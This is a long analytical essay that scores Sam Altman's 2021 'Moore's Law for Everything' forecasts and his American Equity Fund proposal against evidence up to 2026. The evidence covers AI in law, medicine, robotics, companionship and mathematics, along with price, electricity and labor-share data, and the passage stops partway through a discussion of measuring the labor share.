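# Sam Altman's "Moore's Law for Everything" (2021): its forecasts and proposals scored against outcomes

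## What the 2021 essay forecast and proposed

Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, published the essay *Moore's Law for Everything* on his website on 16 March 2021. He predicted that AI would do a growing share of human work, making goods cheaper and moving economic power from workers to the owners of companies and land. To spread the gains, he proposed an American Equity Fund, which would tax large companies and private land every year and pay the proceeds to all adult citizens. The title refers to Moore's law, the observation that for decades computer chips became twice as powerful for the same price about every two years. Altman wanted housing, education, food and clothing to become cheaper at the same rate.

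Altman was 35 at the time. He had co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and had been president of Y Combinator, a firm that invests in young start-ups, until 2019. He also had a commercial interest in the subject, since a forecast of enormous wealth from AI could help OpenAI raise money to build it, though a proposal to tax such companies was less in its interest. OpenAI began as a nonprofit but later let investors earn a capped return, and it took a billion dollars from Microsoft. Altman told the journalist Ezra Klein in the interview *How Machine Intelligence Will Reshape Wealth And Power* (June 2021) that OpenAI had first looked for public funding and found no interest.

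### AI in March 2021

When the essay came out, OpenAI's main product was GPT-3, a language model, which is a program trained on a vast quantity of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Software developers used it to build other products. Nine days later, OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reported that more than 300 applications used the model and that it produced an average of 4.5 billion words a day. The applications included a tool for summarizing customer complaints and a character in a virtual-reality film. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought this technology to the general public, until 30 November 2022. A million people signed up in the first five days, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2025).

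GPT-3 was weak in the professions that Altman named. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues tested it on multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. It averaged 43.9%. Guessing would score 25%, and the researchers estimated that experts would score about 90%. GPT-3 got 47.4% in college medicine and did little better than chance in professional law. Its confidence differed from its accuracy by up to 24 percentage points in some subjects. To try to do better in law, the researchers trained a different, smaller model on about 1.6 million summaries of court cases, but it reached only 36.1%.

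Software trained to review contracts was further along. *CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) tested models on 510 contracts in which law students, checked by lawyers, had marked 41 kinds of important clause. When the best model was set to find 80% of the relevant clauses, only 44% of the passages it highlighted were relevant. A model from 2018 scored 8.2% on the same measure. Performance was still low but improving quickly, and Altman was counting on the improvement to continue.

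### The argument

Altman's case for the Fund rests on a chain of claims about technology, prices and power, which ends in a recommendation about tax.

1. Software will do more and more of the work that people now do. Altman expects the pace to quicken, because smart machines will help people make smarter ones.
2. The price of labor will fall, and the price of goods and services will fall with it, since labor is the driving cost at many stages of production. His example is a house. If robots build it with solar power, on land the buyer already owns and from materials mined on the spot, it costs little more than the rent of the robots. If other robots made those robots, the rent is low too.
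3. Power will shift from labor to capital, meaning from people who live by their work to people who own assets. Altman described the mechanism to Klein: creating a model takes a great deal of money, but afterwards each extra answer costs almost nothing. A lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour then has to compete with a few cents of electricity.
4. Taxing income will work ever less well. Altman thinks progressive income taxes have already done a poor job of reducing inequality. He expects people to go on having jobs, but many of those jobs will create little of what the economy now counts as value.
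5. The government should therefore tax companies and land, which Altman expects to be the two dominant sources of wealth, and make every citizen an owner.

William Gale, a tax specialist at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, supported the fourth step in a seminar with Altman about the essay, published as GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022). Gale agreed that the income tax had been shifting from capital toward labor, so relying on it more would mostly mean taxing work.

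The second and third steps are hard to reconcile. Competition that pushes prices down toward the cost of electricity also reduces the profits that make companies worth taxing. If owners instead keep the savings as profit, customers don't benefit from them. Andrew Trask raised a version of this problem at the GovAI seminar, asking whether a fully automated company with healthy competitors would charge for its products at all. Altman, who had a minute to reply, said people would still pay above cost for status, exclusivity and beautiful engineering. That is plausible for some goods, but the Fund depends on it being true for a large part of the stock market. Prices could fall while profits rise if people buy far more as things get cheaper, or if productivity grows faster than competition can erode profits for a long while. Altman's plan relies on something like this happening.

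The house example also leaves out the price of land, because the buyer already owns it. When Klein suggested that housing was mainly a zoning problem, Altman conceded that technology was "a necessary, but not sufficient" part of the answer. At the seminar, he said that his technological predictions might be better than average but that his economic and policy predictions were "probably bad".

### The forecasts and their deadlines

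Altman's predictions differ a good deal in how firmly he committed himself. The deadlines below run from the date of publication.

| Claim | Deadline | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Programs read legal documents and give medical advice | March 2026 | Dated forecast |
| Programs do assembly-line work | March 2031 | Dated forecast |
| Programs "maybe" become companions | March 2031 | Dated forecast, hedged |
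| Programs do almost everything, including new scientific discoveries | The decades after that | Forecast with no end date |
| Power shifts further from labor to capital | None | Undated forecast |
| The price of many kinds of labor falls toward zero | None | Conditional on "sufficiently powerful AI" |
| Economic growth becomes extremely rapid | None | Conditional on AI starting to arrive |
| Most people end up worse off | None | Conditional on policy failing to adapt |
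| Everything halves in price every two years | None | Aspiration |

The conditional forecasts are much harder to prove wrong than the dated ones, because if wages hold up, a defender can always answer that AI is not yet powerful enough. Until it is, readers can only check whether prices, pay and growth are moving in the predicted direction.

When explaining what the Fund would pay after a decade, Altman (2021) adds that the money will buy much more than it did in 2021, because technology "will have greatly reduced the cost of goods and services". This amounts to a price forecast for around 2031, though he makes it in passing and gives no figure.

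The halving of prices every two years, which gives the essay its title, is more useful as a benchmark for price changes than as a forecast to be marked right or wrong. Altman introduces it with "Imagine a world" and calls "Moore's Law for everything" a rallying cry. Taken literally, it would cut the price of a $320,000 house to $10,000 in ten years. At the GovAI seminar, Altman did predict something narrower, that the cost of intelligence would halve every two years, or every 18 months. Gale said he was not reading the essay literally, and thought Altman could claim a victory if productivity doubled every four years in half the economy.

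### The weak and strong readings

The forecast for 2026 is that "computer programs that can think will read legal documents and give medical advice". On a weak reading, this comes true if software does these things at all, such as summarizing a lease or answering a question about a rash. On a strong reading, software must do them well enough for people to rely on it without a lawyer or doctor.

Altman's wording fits both readings because "read" and "give" set no standard of performance, and he does not say how accurate the advice must be or whether a professional checks it. The phrase "programs that can think" supports the strong reading, as does a later passage on AI doctors that diagnose better than any human, though he presents that as something "we can imagine".

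Three months later, when Klein asked what AI would do in ten years, Altman described chatbots that could act as an expert doctor or lawyer, which puts full expertise at about 2031. He assumed that people would still go to a human lawyer, partly for the legal protection, and that AI would make that lawyer 10 or 100 times more efficient. So for law, he seems to have meant something weaker than the strong reading. His view of medicine is less clear, because in the same conversation he expected AI advisers "in the coming years" to give better medical advice than people could perhaps get anywhere else.

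The weak reading has a drawback too, because software already came close to meeting it when the essay appeared. Programs were picking clauses out of contracts, though badly, and GPT-3 would give some kind of answer to almost any question. Reading a document in Altman's sense could mean either the lowest or the highest level of a contract lawyer's work, as Hendrycks and colleagues describe them in their contract study. The lowest is finding the relevant clauses and noting what they say. The highest is "counseling", where an experienced lawyer who knows the client's business weighs the risks and advises on what to do.

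Scores differ depending on how the forecast is read. The entry *Sam Altman* in an anonymous online archive of AI predictions uses the strong reading and marks the forecast as incorrect because no system does the work reliably at a professional standard without human oversight. The entry also gives the predicted arrival as 2025, which is a year too early, and counts the absence of AI from assembly lines as a failure, although Altman had allowed ten years for it.

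### The American Equity Fund

Altman offered the Fund as a "conversation starter". *American Equity*, an earlier blog post of his that Quartz covered in November 2017, proposed giving every adult citizen a yearly share of US GDP. The payments would start at a few hundred dollars each and rise to a total of 10–20% of GDP. The 2021 version replaces the share of GDP with two taxes on assets.

Companies above a certain valuation would pay 2.5% of their market value each year in shares. Altman suggests the easiest way is to issue new ones. A company with 1,000 shares would issue about 26 more to the Fund, which would then own 2.5% of the enlarged total. The company would spend no cash, and the cost would fall on existing shareholders, whose stakes would each shrink by 2.5%. Owners of private land would pay 2.5% of its value each year in dollars. Every citizen over 18 would receive a yearly distribution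 of both shares and dollars, to use as they liked.

Altman prefers a tax on market value to one on profits because companies can disguise profits, defer them or move them abroad. He told the seminar that a wealth tax on individuals would be great but too hard to administer, whereas anyone can look up a company's share price. Paying people in shares is also meant to change their attitudes. He said that people given $3,000 will resent Amazon's founder when the company's stock rises 25%, but people given one Amazon share will be pleased. His land tax borrows from Henry George, the 19th-century American economist who proposed a land value tax, a yearly tax on what land is worth without its buildings. A plot gains value largely from the transport, businesses and people around it, so George's followers think the public should get part of the gain.

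The essay also deals with some of the practical difficulties:

- Private companies with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue could let the tax build up for a limited number of years until they went public, or eventually settle it in cash.
- A company that moved abroad would still owe the tax if it earned enough of its revenue in America.
- Federal or local assessors would value land. If separating land from buildings proved too difficult, the government could tax both together at a lower rate.
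- A constitutional amendment would fix the permitted range of tax rates, so that voters could not keep raising their own payments.
- Nobody could sell or borrow against future distributions.

Altman thought a larger problem was that companies would have an incentive to return money to shareholders instead of investing it in growth, and he did not propose a solution.

### How Altman reached $13,500

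Altman estimated that after ten years each adult would get about $13,500 a year. He valued US companies at $50 trillion and private land at $30 trillion, assumed both would double in a decade, and subtracted 15% because the tax itself would lower asset prices.

| Step | Companies | Land | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value in 2021 | $50 trillion | $30 trillion | $80 trillion |
| Doubled over ten years | $100 trillion | $60 trillion | $160 trillion |
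| After a 15% fall | $85 trillion | $51 trillion | $136 trillion |
| Tax at 2.5% | $2.125 trillion | $1.275 trillion | $3.4 trillion |
| Per adult (250 million) | $8,500 | $5,100 | $13,600 |

The result is $13,600, which Altman rounds down. About $5,100 of it would be cash and the rest shares, so anyone who needed more cash to live on would have to sell some. The estimate depends less on AI than it may appear to, because Altman bases the doubling of company values on the average of the past century and assumes somewhat faster growth than in the past only for land. If company and land values did not grow, the payment would be $6,800. The estimate is generous in one respect, because Altman applies the tax to the full $50 trillion of company value even though the Fund would exempt smaller firms.

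The timetable is harder to reconcile with the $13,500 figure. To soften the transition, Altman would phase the taxes in and apply the full 2.5% only once GDP had grown by 50% from the date the law passed. He notes that the most recent growth of that size, up to 2019, took 13 years. Even if Congress had passed the law on the day he published, the full rate would apply by March 2031 only if the economy grew by about 4.1% a year, compared with roughly 3.2% over those 13 years. Altman expected AI to provide the extra growth, so the $13,500 does depend on AI, because AI affects when people would start to receive it.

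## Legal documents, medical advice, factory work, companions and discovery

The deadline for the law and medicine forecast was March 2026, so its score depends on what software could do by then. Evidence from later in 2026 shows the pace of progress but doesn't change whether the forecast was met on time. The table gives the scores as of December 2026 under a weak reading (the software does the task at all) and a strong one (people can rely on it without a professional).

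| Task | Deadline | Weak reading | Strong reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading legal documents | March 2026 | Correct | Wrong, though close on some narrow tasks |
| Giving medical advice | March 2026 | Correct | Wrong |
| Assembly-line work | March 2031 | Barely met, in small trials | Not yet met |
| Companionship | March 2031 | Correct | Unsettled |
| Scientific discovery | After March 2031 | Correct, years early | Met in parts of mathematics |

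### Law

Most American lawyers now use AI, largely for the kind of work Altman named. In the survey behind Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026), 70% of lawyers at firms used it at least once a week, and the share using it three or more times a week rose from 27% in 2025 to 47%. They mainly used it for legal research, correspondence, and writing and summarizing documents. According to the State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys’ AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026), use among Texas lawyers rose from 30% to 62% in two years, and ChatGPT was about twice as popular as the leading specialist legal tool. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) reports only modest gains in speed among more than 700 lawyers.

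In a British survey of 2,000 people, 39% said they would consider taking a legal question to AI instead of a solicitor (Rose, 2026, *Many consumers willing to ask AI instead of a solicitor*). Nearly a quarter of those who had turned to AI for advice of any kind said that wrong guidance had caused them a real problem.

American court records suggest that some people are going further and doing without a lawyer. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, found that 16.8% of federal civil cases not brought by prisoners involved a self-represented party in fiscal 2025. For nearly two decades the figure had stayed between 9.5% and 12.1%. Self-representation rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoners' petitions in the same 89 court districts, or 5.7 after allowing for an earlier trend. Prisoners are an imperfect comparison group, because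 about 90% of them already represented themselves and their rate had little room to rise. But the increase was largest in cases where plaintiffs have a lot to write. The share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 26% to 38.5% in civil rights suits, but by only about two points in injury claims. The records don't show who used a chatbot, so AI is a likely but unproven cause.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the software reads paperwork from debt cases in Los Angeles. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the court can rule for the creditor by default, but its staff must first check the paperwork against more than a dozen legal requirements, in about four minutes per case. The researchers audited 188 cases that the court had approved and found that 4% had defects that should have blocked the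 judgment entirely.

They then built an assistant on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. It searches the case file, which averages about 55 pages, assesses whether the case meets each of seven requirements, and highlights the passages it relied on. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students, randomly assigned to work with or without the assistant, each reviewed 12 cases. Students who had it were right 5.3 percentage points more often, a relative gain of 6.0%, and took 25.9% less time on each requirement.

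The assistant alone also beat the unaided students on all seven requirements. On the hardest, checking whether the creditor had sued in time, it scored 87%, compared with 78% for unaided students and 88% for students using it. This is close to the strong reading for one narrow job. But experienced court staff would be a tougher comparison, and students using the assistant sometimes accepted wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right. The job is also one of the simpler kinds of legal reading.

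An earlier experiment covered more varied work. Daniel Schwarcz, Sam Manning and colleagues gave 127 law students six realistic assignments (LawNext, *Another New Study of Legal AI*, 2025). Each student did two without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview model and two with Vincent AI, a legal research tool (Michigan Law Quadrangle, 2025). Students produced better work with AI on four of the six assignments.

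The software still fails most longer assignments. It had looked more capable in 2023, when OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored in about the top tenth of bar exam takers. Eric Martínez, in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), put it no higher than about the 69th percentile against a more typical group. Newer tests require complete pieces of work, and on a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey, a model passes a task only if it meets every requirement. Zhang and colleagues, who work for a company that makes competing tests, report that the best pass rate rose from about 7% in May 2026 to 25% in October.

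That scoring is harsh because one missed requirement fails the whole task. In a separate evaluation of the same benchmark, the best model met about 83% of the requirements. If a task had ten requirements and the model had an independent 83% chance of meeting each, it would pass the task about 16% of the time. A draft that meets most of the requirements can save a lawyer hours, but it's less useful to a client who can't tell which part is wrong.

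Invented citations are the best-known failure. A database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin lists 2,334 cases worldwide (Robert 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). His quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and the fourth quarter had 117 by late November. Charlotin credits the decline mainly to better models and doesn't consider the problem a major one. His count leaves out fake citations that no court noticed. Most cases involve people without a lawyer, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

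Other mistakes are harder to catch. Hicks describes research in which even the strongest models conceded points their client didn't need to give up, dropped good arguments, or relied on rulings that a court had since set aside. A citation checker can show that a cited ruling exists, but only someone who knows the client's case will notice a needless concession. In March 2026 people could not safely use the models for this work without such a person checking it, so the strong reading failed.

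### Medicine

Medical advice from chatbots was common before the deadline. In a late-2025 survey of more than 5,500 people, one in four American adults said they had used AI for health information, according to HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026). More than half of those users said they used it to supplement their care, before or after seeing a doctor. Among those who had used it in the past month, 27% said they didn't want to pay for a visit and 14% said they couldn't pay for one.

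By June 2026 the share was 34% in Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), which used a slightly different question. It also found that a quarter of all adults used chatbots to work out what was causing their symptoms, and the answers they get are advice by any ordinary definition. OpenAI says more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, according to *OpenAI上线ChatGPT Health* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

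Whether the advice helps is less certain. Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026). Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either one of three chatbots or whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

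| | Names a relevant condition | Picks the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people with chatbots did no better than those without. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all released in spring 2024, about two years before Altman's deadline. Current models have more medical knowledge, but a lack of it wasn't the main problem in this study.

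The gap comes from the conversation between patient and chatbot. A test question includes every relevant fact, but a patient has to know which symptoms to mention, and participants often left out important ones. The patient then has to pick the right explanation from the several the chatbot offers and judge how urgent it is. Participants frequently failed to name the correct condition even when the chatbot had suggested it. Newer models could close some of this gap by asking more questions, as a doctor does, but scoring higher on exams wouldn't close it.

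Results are better when the user is a clinician. OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, studied 39,849 patient visits in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). Their software, also based on GPT-4o, checked clinicians' notes during the visit and warned of possible mistakes. Physicians who later reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the software. A clinician knows what to write down and can dismiss a bad suggestion, which probably explains much of the difference from the British study. The result therefore supports using AI to assist doctors but is little evidence that it could replace them.

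Utah has gone furthest toward letting AI act without a doctor. In January 2026, two months before the deadline, the state began a pilot in which software from the start-up Doctronic renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. A renewal is an easy case because a doctor has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug.

A second pilot goes further. Since October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health has issued new acne prescriptions to patients who haven't visited a doctor, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of creams and other skin treatments. A physician must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review prescriptions after the AI has issued them, and from then on they check a sample every week. This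 is the kind of care the strong reading describes, but the pilot covers one mild condition and began seven months too late.

OpenAI's own rules also fall short of the strong reading. The usage policies it revised in October 2025 forbid tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. But since July 2026, Americans have been able to connect their medical records to ChatGPT so that it can discuss their results with them, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Explaining someone's results is close to giving tailored advice, and many users probably don't notice the difference.

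### Factory work

The International Federation of Robotics counted about three million industrial robots in factories at the end of 2020. Most repeat programmed movements at a workstation designed around them. If those robots counted, the forecast would already have been true when Altman made it, so a fairer test is whether machines that learn their skills and can switch between jobs do work that fixed automation could not.

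The best-documented example is at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. In November 2025 the start-up Figure reported that its Figure 02 humanoid robots had run there for more than 1,250 hours over 11 months, loading over 90,000 sheet-metal parts and helping to build more than 30,000 cars. The robots lifted each part from a rack and placed it in a fixture, to within about 5 millimeters, for conventional robots to weld. Their total running time equals about half a year's work for one person working ten-hour shifts five days a week. That is enough for the weak reading if loading a welding station counts as assembly-line work, but it is very little labor for a car industry.

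Agility Robotics said in November 2025 that its Digit robots had moved more than 100,000 plastic containers at a logistics site in Georgia, which is useful work but simpler than assembling a product. Hyundai, which owns the robot maker Boston Dynamics, announced in January 2026 that its Atlas humanoids would start sorting parts at its Georgia factory in 2028 and assemble components by 2030. If Hyundai keeps to that plan, the robots would begin assembly work about a year before Altman's deadline.

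Altman's own estimate leaves little time for factories to adopt the robots. In an interview on 28 July 2026, which 龙 covered in Chinese in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, he said he expected robotics to have its equivalent of the ChatGPT launch in two to three years, when ordinary people could give a robot an instruction and watch it do the job. He also said AI still couldn't do complex physical tasks alone. A breakthrough between mid-2028 and mid-2029 would leave manufacturers 20 to 32 months to install the machines and make them reliable. That would easily be enough time for the weak reading to come true. The strong reading needs robots that work whole shifts without a technician standing by, and factories usually take years to adopt new equipment.

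### Companions

Altman hedged his forecast of AI companions with "maybe", and it came true early. Common Sense Media, an American group that studies children's use of media, surveyed 1,060 teenagers for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025). It found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% used one regularly. About a third had used one for social interaction or a relationship, including friendship and romance. Boys Who Cried AI, the anonymous archive of predictions, counts this forecast as a failure too, on the grounds that no system serves as a general companion, but that is hard to reconcile with the survey.

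Companion chatbots don't replace a professional, so a reasonable version of the strong reading asks whether people can rely on a chatbot for company without ending up worse off. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a four-week experiment with 981 people. They randomly assigned participants to a text chatbot or one of two voice versions, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Voice at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage faded among heavy users. Across all the groups, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable.

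The experiment can't establish whether loneliness or longer chats came first, because participants decided for themselves how long to chat, and lonely people may have chatted more. It also had no group without a chatbot. Public opinion is more negative than this evidence. In the Pew survey from June 2026, 39% of Americans said chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for loneliness, and 19% said they do more to help, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026). Many respondents had presumably never used a chatbot for loneliness.

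New York and California regulated companion services without waiting for better studies. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires the services to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they're not talking to a human. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, has similar requirements. It also requires services to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break, and it lets people sue companies that violate it.

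### Discovery

Altman expected programs to make new scientific discoveries in the decades after they learned factory work and perhaps companionship. On 20 November 2026, more than four years before that period was due to begin, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field. Alpöge steered the early work, and Claude did most of the final stretch (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, November 2026).

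The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. In October, OpenAI's models had already proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. Nobody has to take such results on trust, because the checking program accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who wrote it. In this part of mathematics even the strong reading holds, at least for whether the answer is right, though people still chose the problems.

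Laboratory science is moving more slowly. Rentosertib, a lung disease drug that Insilico Medicine developed with generative AI, reached its first patient in a late-stage trial in September 2026. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that the company plans to enroll 320 patients over 52 weeks. In the same article, Altman expects big progress in biology and medicine next, but he concedes that experts disagree about how much AI can speed up a field where experiments are slow and data is limited.

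Altman's sequence roughly follows how difficult people find the work, which turned out to be a poor guide to how soon AI could do it. The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in the 1980s that it is easier to give computers an adult's reasoning than a one-year-old's perception and movement. Altman only partly took this into account, since he put law and medicine before factory work but discovery after it.

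Two other factors predict the actual order better: whether the work consists of text or symbols, and how quickly and safely a program's mistakes can be detected. A model can attempt a proof thousands of times, and a checker can quickly reject the failures. A robot that drops a part loses time and may damage something, and a bad diagnosis may not come to light for months. Companionship doesn't require a correct answer, which helps explain why it spread so early.

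The order matters for the rest of Altman's argument because the cheap house he forecast depends on robots, the part of the forecast that has advanced least. Altman seems aware of the problem. In the July interview that 龙 published, he said the truly crazy outcome would be an AI that can do anything in the cloud while the physical world still lacks the automation to carry it out.

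## Prices, pay and growth

Most of what Americans buy has become more expensive since Altman published the essay. The table below compares the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2021) for March with its *Consumer Price Index* (2026) for October. The index is the official US measure of what households pay for a fixed range of goods and services. The tuition and television figures come from US Inflation Calculator and Official Data, two websites that republish the bureau's numbers.

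| Item | Price change, March 2021 to October 2026 | Change relative to all items |
|---|---|---|
| All items | +27.4% | n/a |
| Electricity | +42.1% | +11.5% |
| Shelter | +31.1% | +2.9% |
| Food | +29.6% | +1.7% |
| Clothing | +14.7% | −10.0% |
| College tuition | +14.5% | −10.2% |
| Medical care | +13.5% | −10.9% |
| Televisions (2021 to 2025, yearly averages) | −31.5% | about −42% |

Altman expected goods and services to be much cheaper by about 2031. More than halfway to that date, they cost more than in 2021. He presented the halving of all prices every two years only as an aspiration. At that rate, prices would now be at about 14% of their 2021 level.

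The overall rise in prices is weak evidence about AI's effect on prices. Pandemic shortages, government spending and the war in Ukraine all pushed prices up in 2021 and 2022. The Federal Reserve also aims for 2% inflation, so it would try to offset a general fall in prices even if AI caused one. The last column is a better test because it shows what became cheaper or more expensive compared with everything else.

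Medical care and tuition have both become about 10% cheaper on that measure, but AI probably had little to do with it. Tuition was already almost flat in March 2021, up 0.3% from a year earlier. It rose faster as AI spread, and in September 2026 it was 4% higher than a year earlier, the fastest rise since 2014. The index uses colleges' list prices and excludes financial aid, as Advisor Perspectives points out, so it can fail to reflect changes in what students pay.

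Physicians' fees rose only 8.4%, while hospital prices rose 29.1%. Physicians do the work that a chatbot might replace, but insurers and the government largely set their fees, so the slow growth isn't good evidence of competition from software. The October 2026 index has no published figure for lawyers, the other profession Altman named.

Televisions are the only item in the table that fell in price, and they were getting cheaper long before modern AI. Their price has fallen by 98% since 1997, while tuition has more than tripled, according to Our World in Data's *Explore updated data on how consumer prices have changed*. Even that fall amounts to a halving about every five years, and in yearly figures going back to 1950, television prices never halved within two years. Part of the fall reflects better quality, because statisticians treat a larger, sharper screen at the same price as a price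 cut, so shoppers don't see a 98% discount (Sherwood News, *TVs don’t actually cost 98% less than they used to*).

### AI, electricity and memory chips

AI itself has become cheaper much faster than the rate the essay used as its benchmark. Altman wrote in a February 2025 blog post, *Three Observations*, that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. His narrower forecast at the GovAI seminar, a halving every 18 months to two years, therefore came true, and the cost fell much faster than he predicted.

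Altman's main example overstates how much prices fell. He wrote that the price per token, the small chunk of text by which AI companies charge, fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. GPT-4o launched at $5 and $15, a four- to sixfold drop. The 150-fold figure fits GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that cost 15 and 60 cents. But prices did fall quickly. Gundlach and colleagues, in *The Price of Progress* (2025), found that the cost of reaching the same benchmark scores fell by a factor of five to ten each year.

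Customers' bills haven't fallen at that rate, because people move to more capable models. Altman also writes in the post that a model's intelligence grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources that go into it, so each equal step up in ability requires multiplying the resources. Someone who always wants the best model can therefore keep paying as much as before, or more, while last year's model becomes very cheap.

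AI's demand for electricity and chips can also make other things more expensive. The price of electricity rose more than any other price in the table, but AI probably didn't cause most of that increase. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that states where demand grew fastest between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price increases, because utilities could spread the fixed costs of the grid over more sales. Higher natural gas prices and spending on power lines explain more of the rise.

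That pattern may not last where data centers come online faster than new power plants. PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, pays power plants to guarantee they will be available, and customers cover those payments through their bills. Its independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the payments for 2025–26, nearly two-thirds of the total, to data centers.

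AI's effect on memory chip prices is clearer. AI servers need a special kind of fast memory, and manufacturers have moved production toward it and away from the memory used in ordinary computers. In February 2026 the market research firm TrendForce expected contract prices for ordinary memory to rise by 90–95% in one quarter. Consumers may now be paying some of that increase. The official price index for computers and related devices rose by about 5.8% between July and October 2026, after falling by 3.2% in the year to March 2021, though import tariffs could also be part of the reason for the rise.

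### Why cheap software doesn't make a house cheap

Cheaper AI can lower a product's price by no more than the cost of the work it replaces. If AI can do labor that makes up 10% of the product's cost, eliminating that labor cost saves at most 10%, and cutting it by 90% saves 9%. To halve the price, AI has to eliminate at least half of the product's cost.

For example, the builder's overhead, marketing and sales commissions made up about 9% of the average price of a new house in the National Association of Home Builders' cost survey for 2024. This is roughly the part that involves office work. Construction accounted for 64% and the finished plot for about 14%, with most of the rest going to profit. If software did all the office work for free and the builder passed on the whole saving, the essay's $320,000 house would still cost about $290,000.

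Altman answers that robots would also do the construction work, so machines could remove a growing share of the cost. The reasoning is sound, but cheap housing would then depend on robots that have so far worked only in small factory trials.

Rising productivity can also push some prices up, as the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. When productivity rises in one part of the economy, wages rise there, and employers elsewhere have to pay more to keep their staff. Work still done by hand then becomes more expensive. This helps explain why tuition and childcare prices rose for decades while televisions became cheaper, and it could make plumbers and nurses more expensive in an economy where software is cheap.

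Land is a harder problem for the essay because robots can't make more of it where people want to live. Altman hoped housing would become much cheaper, but his estimate of the Fund's payments assumes that land values double in ten years, apart from a 15% drop he expected the tax to cause.

The tax doesn't come close to offsetting the doubling, because land that doubles in value and then loses 15% still costs 70% more than it did at the start. Suppose that land accounts for $100,000 of the price of a $320,000 house. The land would then cost $170,000, and the building would have to become 32% cheaper before a buyer saved anything. The buyer would also owe a land tax of $4,250 a year. Someone who already owned the plot, like the buyer in Altman's example, would benefit from cheap construction, but an apartment renter would not have that advantage.

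Altman acknowledged the problem more openly in *Three Observations*. He expected the price of many goods to eventually fall dramatically, but wrote that the price of luxury goods and of limited resources such as land "may rise even more dramatically." Housing includes land, so on this view only the building would get cheaper.

The best defense of the price forecast is that powerful AI and robots aren't yet at work throughout the economy. This is a fair reply for houses and food, but it is less convincing for services that consist mainly of reading and writing, where AI is already widely used and the prices clients pay have not yet collapsed.

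### Pay and profits

Altman predicted that power would shift further from labor to capital. The usual measure of this is the labor share, the part of the income from production that goes to workers as pay and benefits. In American businesses outside farming, it fell to 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since official records began in 1947. It had averaged about 55.6% earlier in the 2020s.

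That average is a better baseline than early 2021, when the pandemic was distorting the figures. Millions of low-paid workers had lost their jobs, and government aid was supporting business incomes. Even with a good baseline, the labor share is difficult to measure:

- Self-employed people earn a mixture of pay and profit, and statisticians have to guess how to divide it. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin (2013), in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share*, attributed about a third of the earlier decline to the way the official figures handle this.
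- The measure counts the cost of replacing worn-out equipment as part of capital's share. AI chips lose their value within a few years, so a boom in data centers can lower the labor share without making owners any richer.

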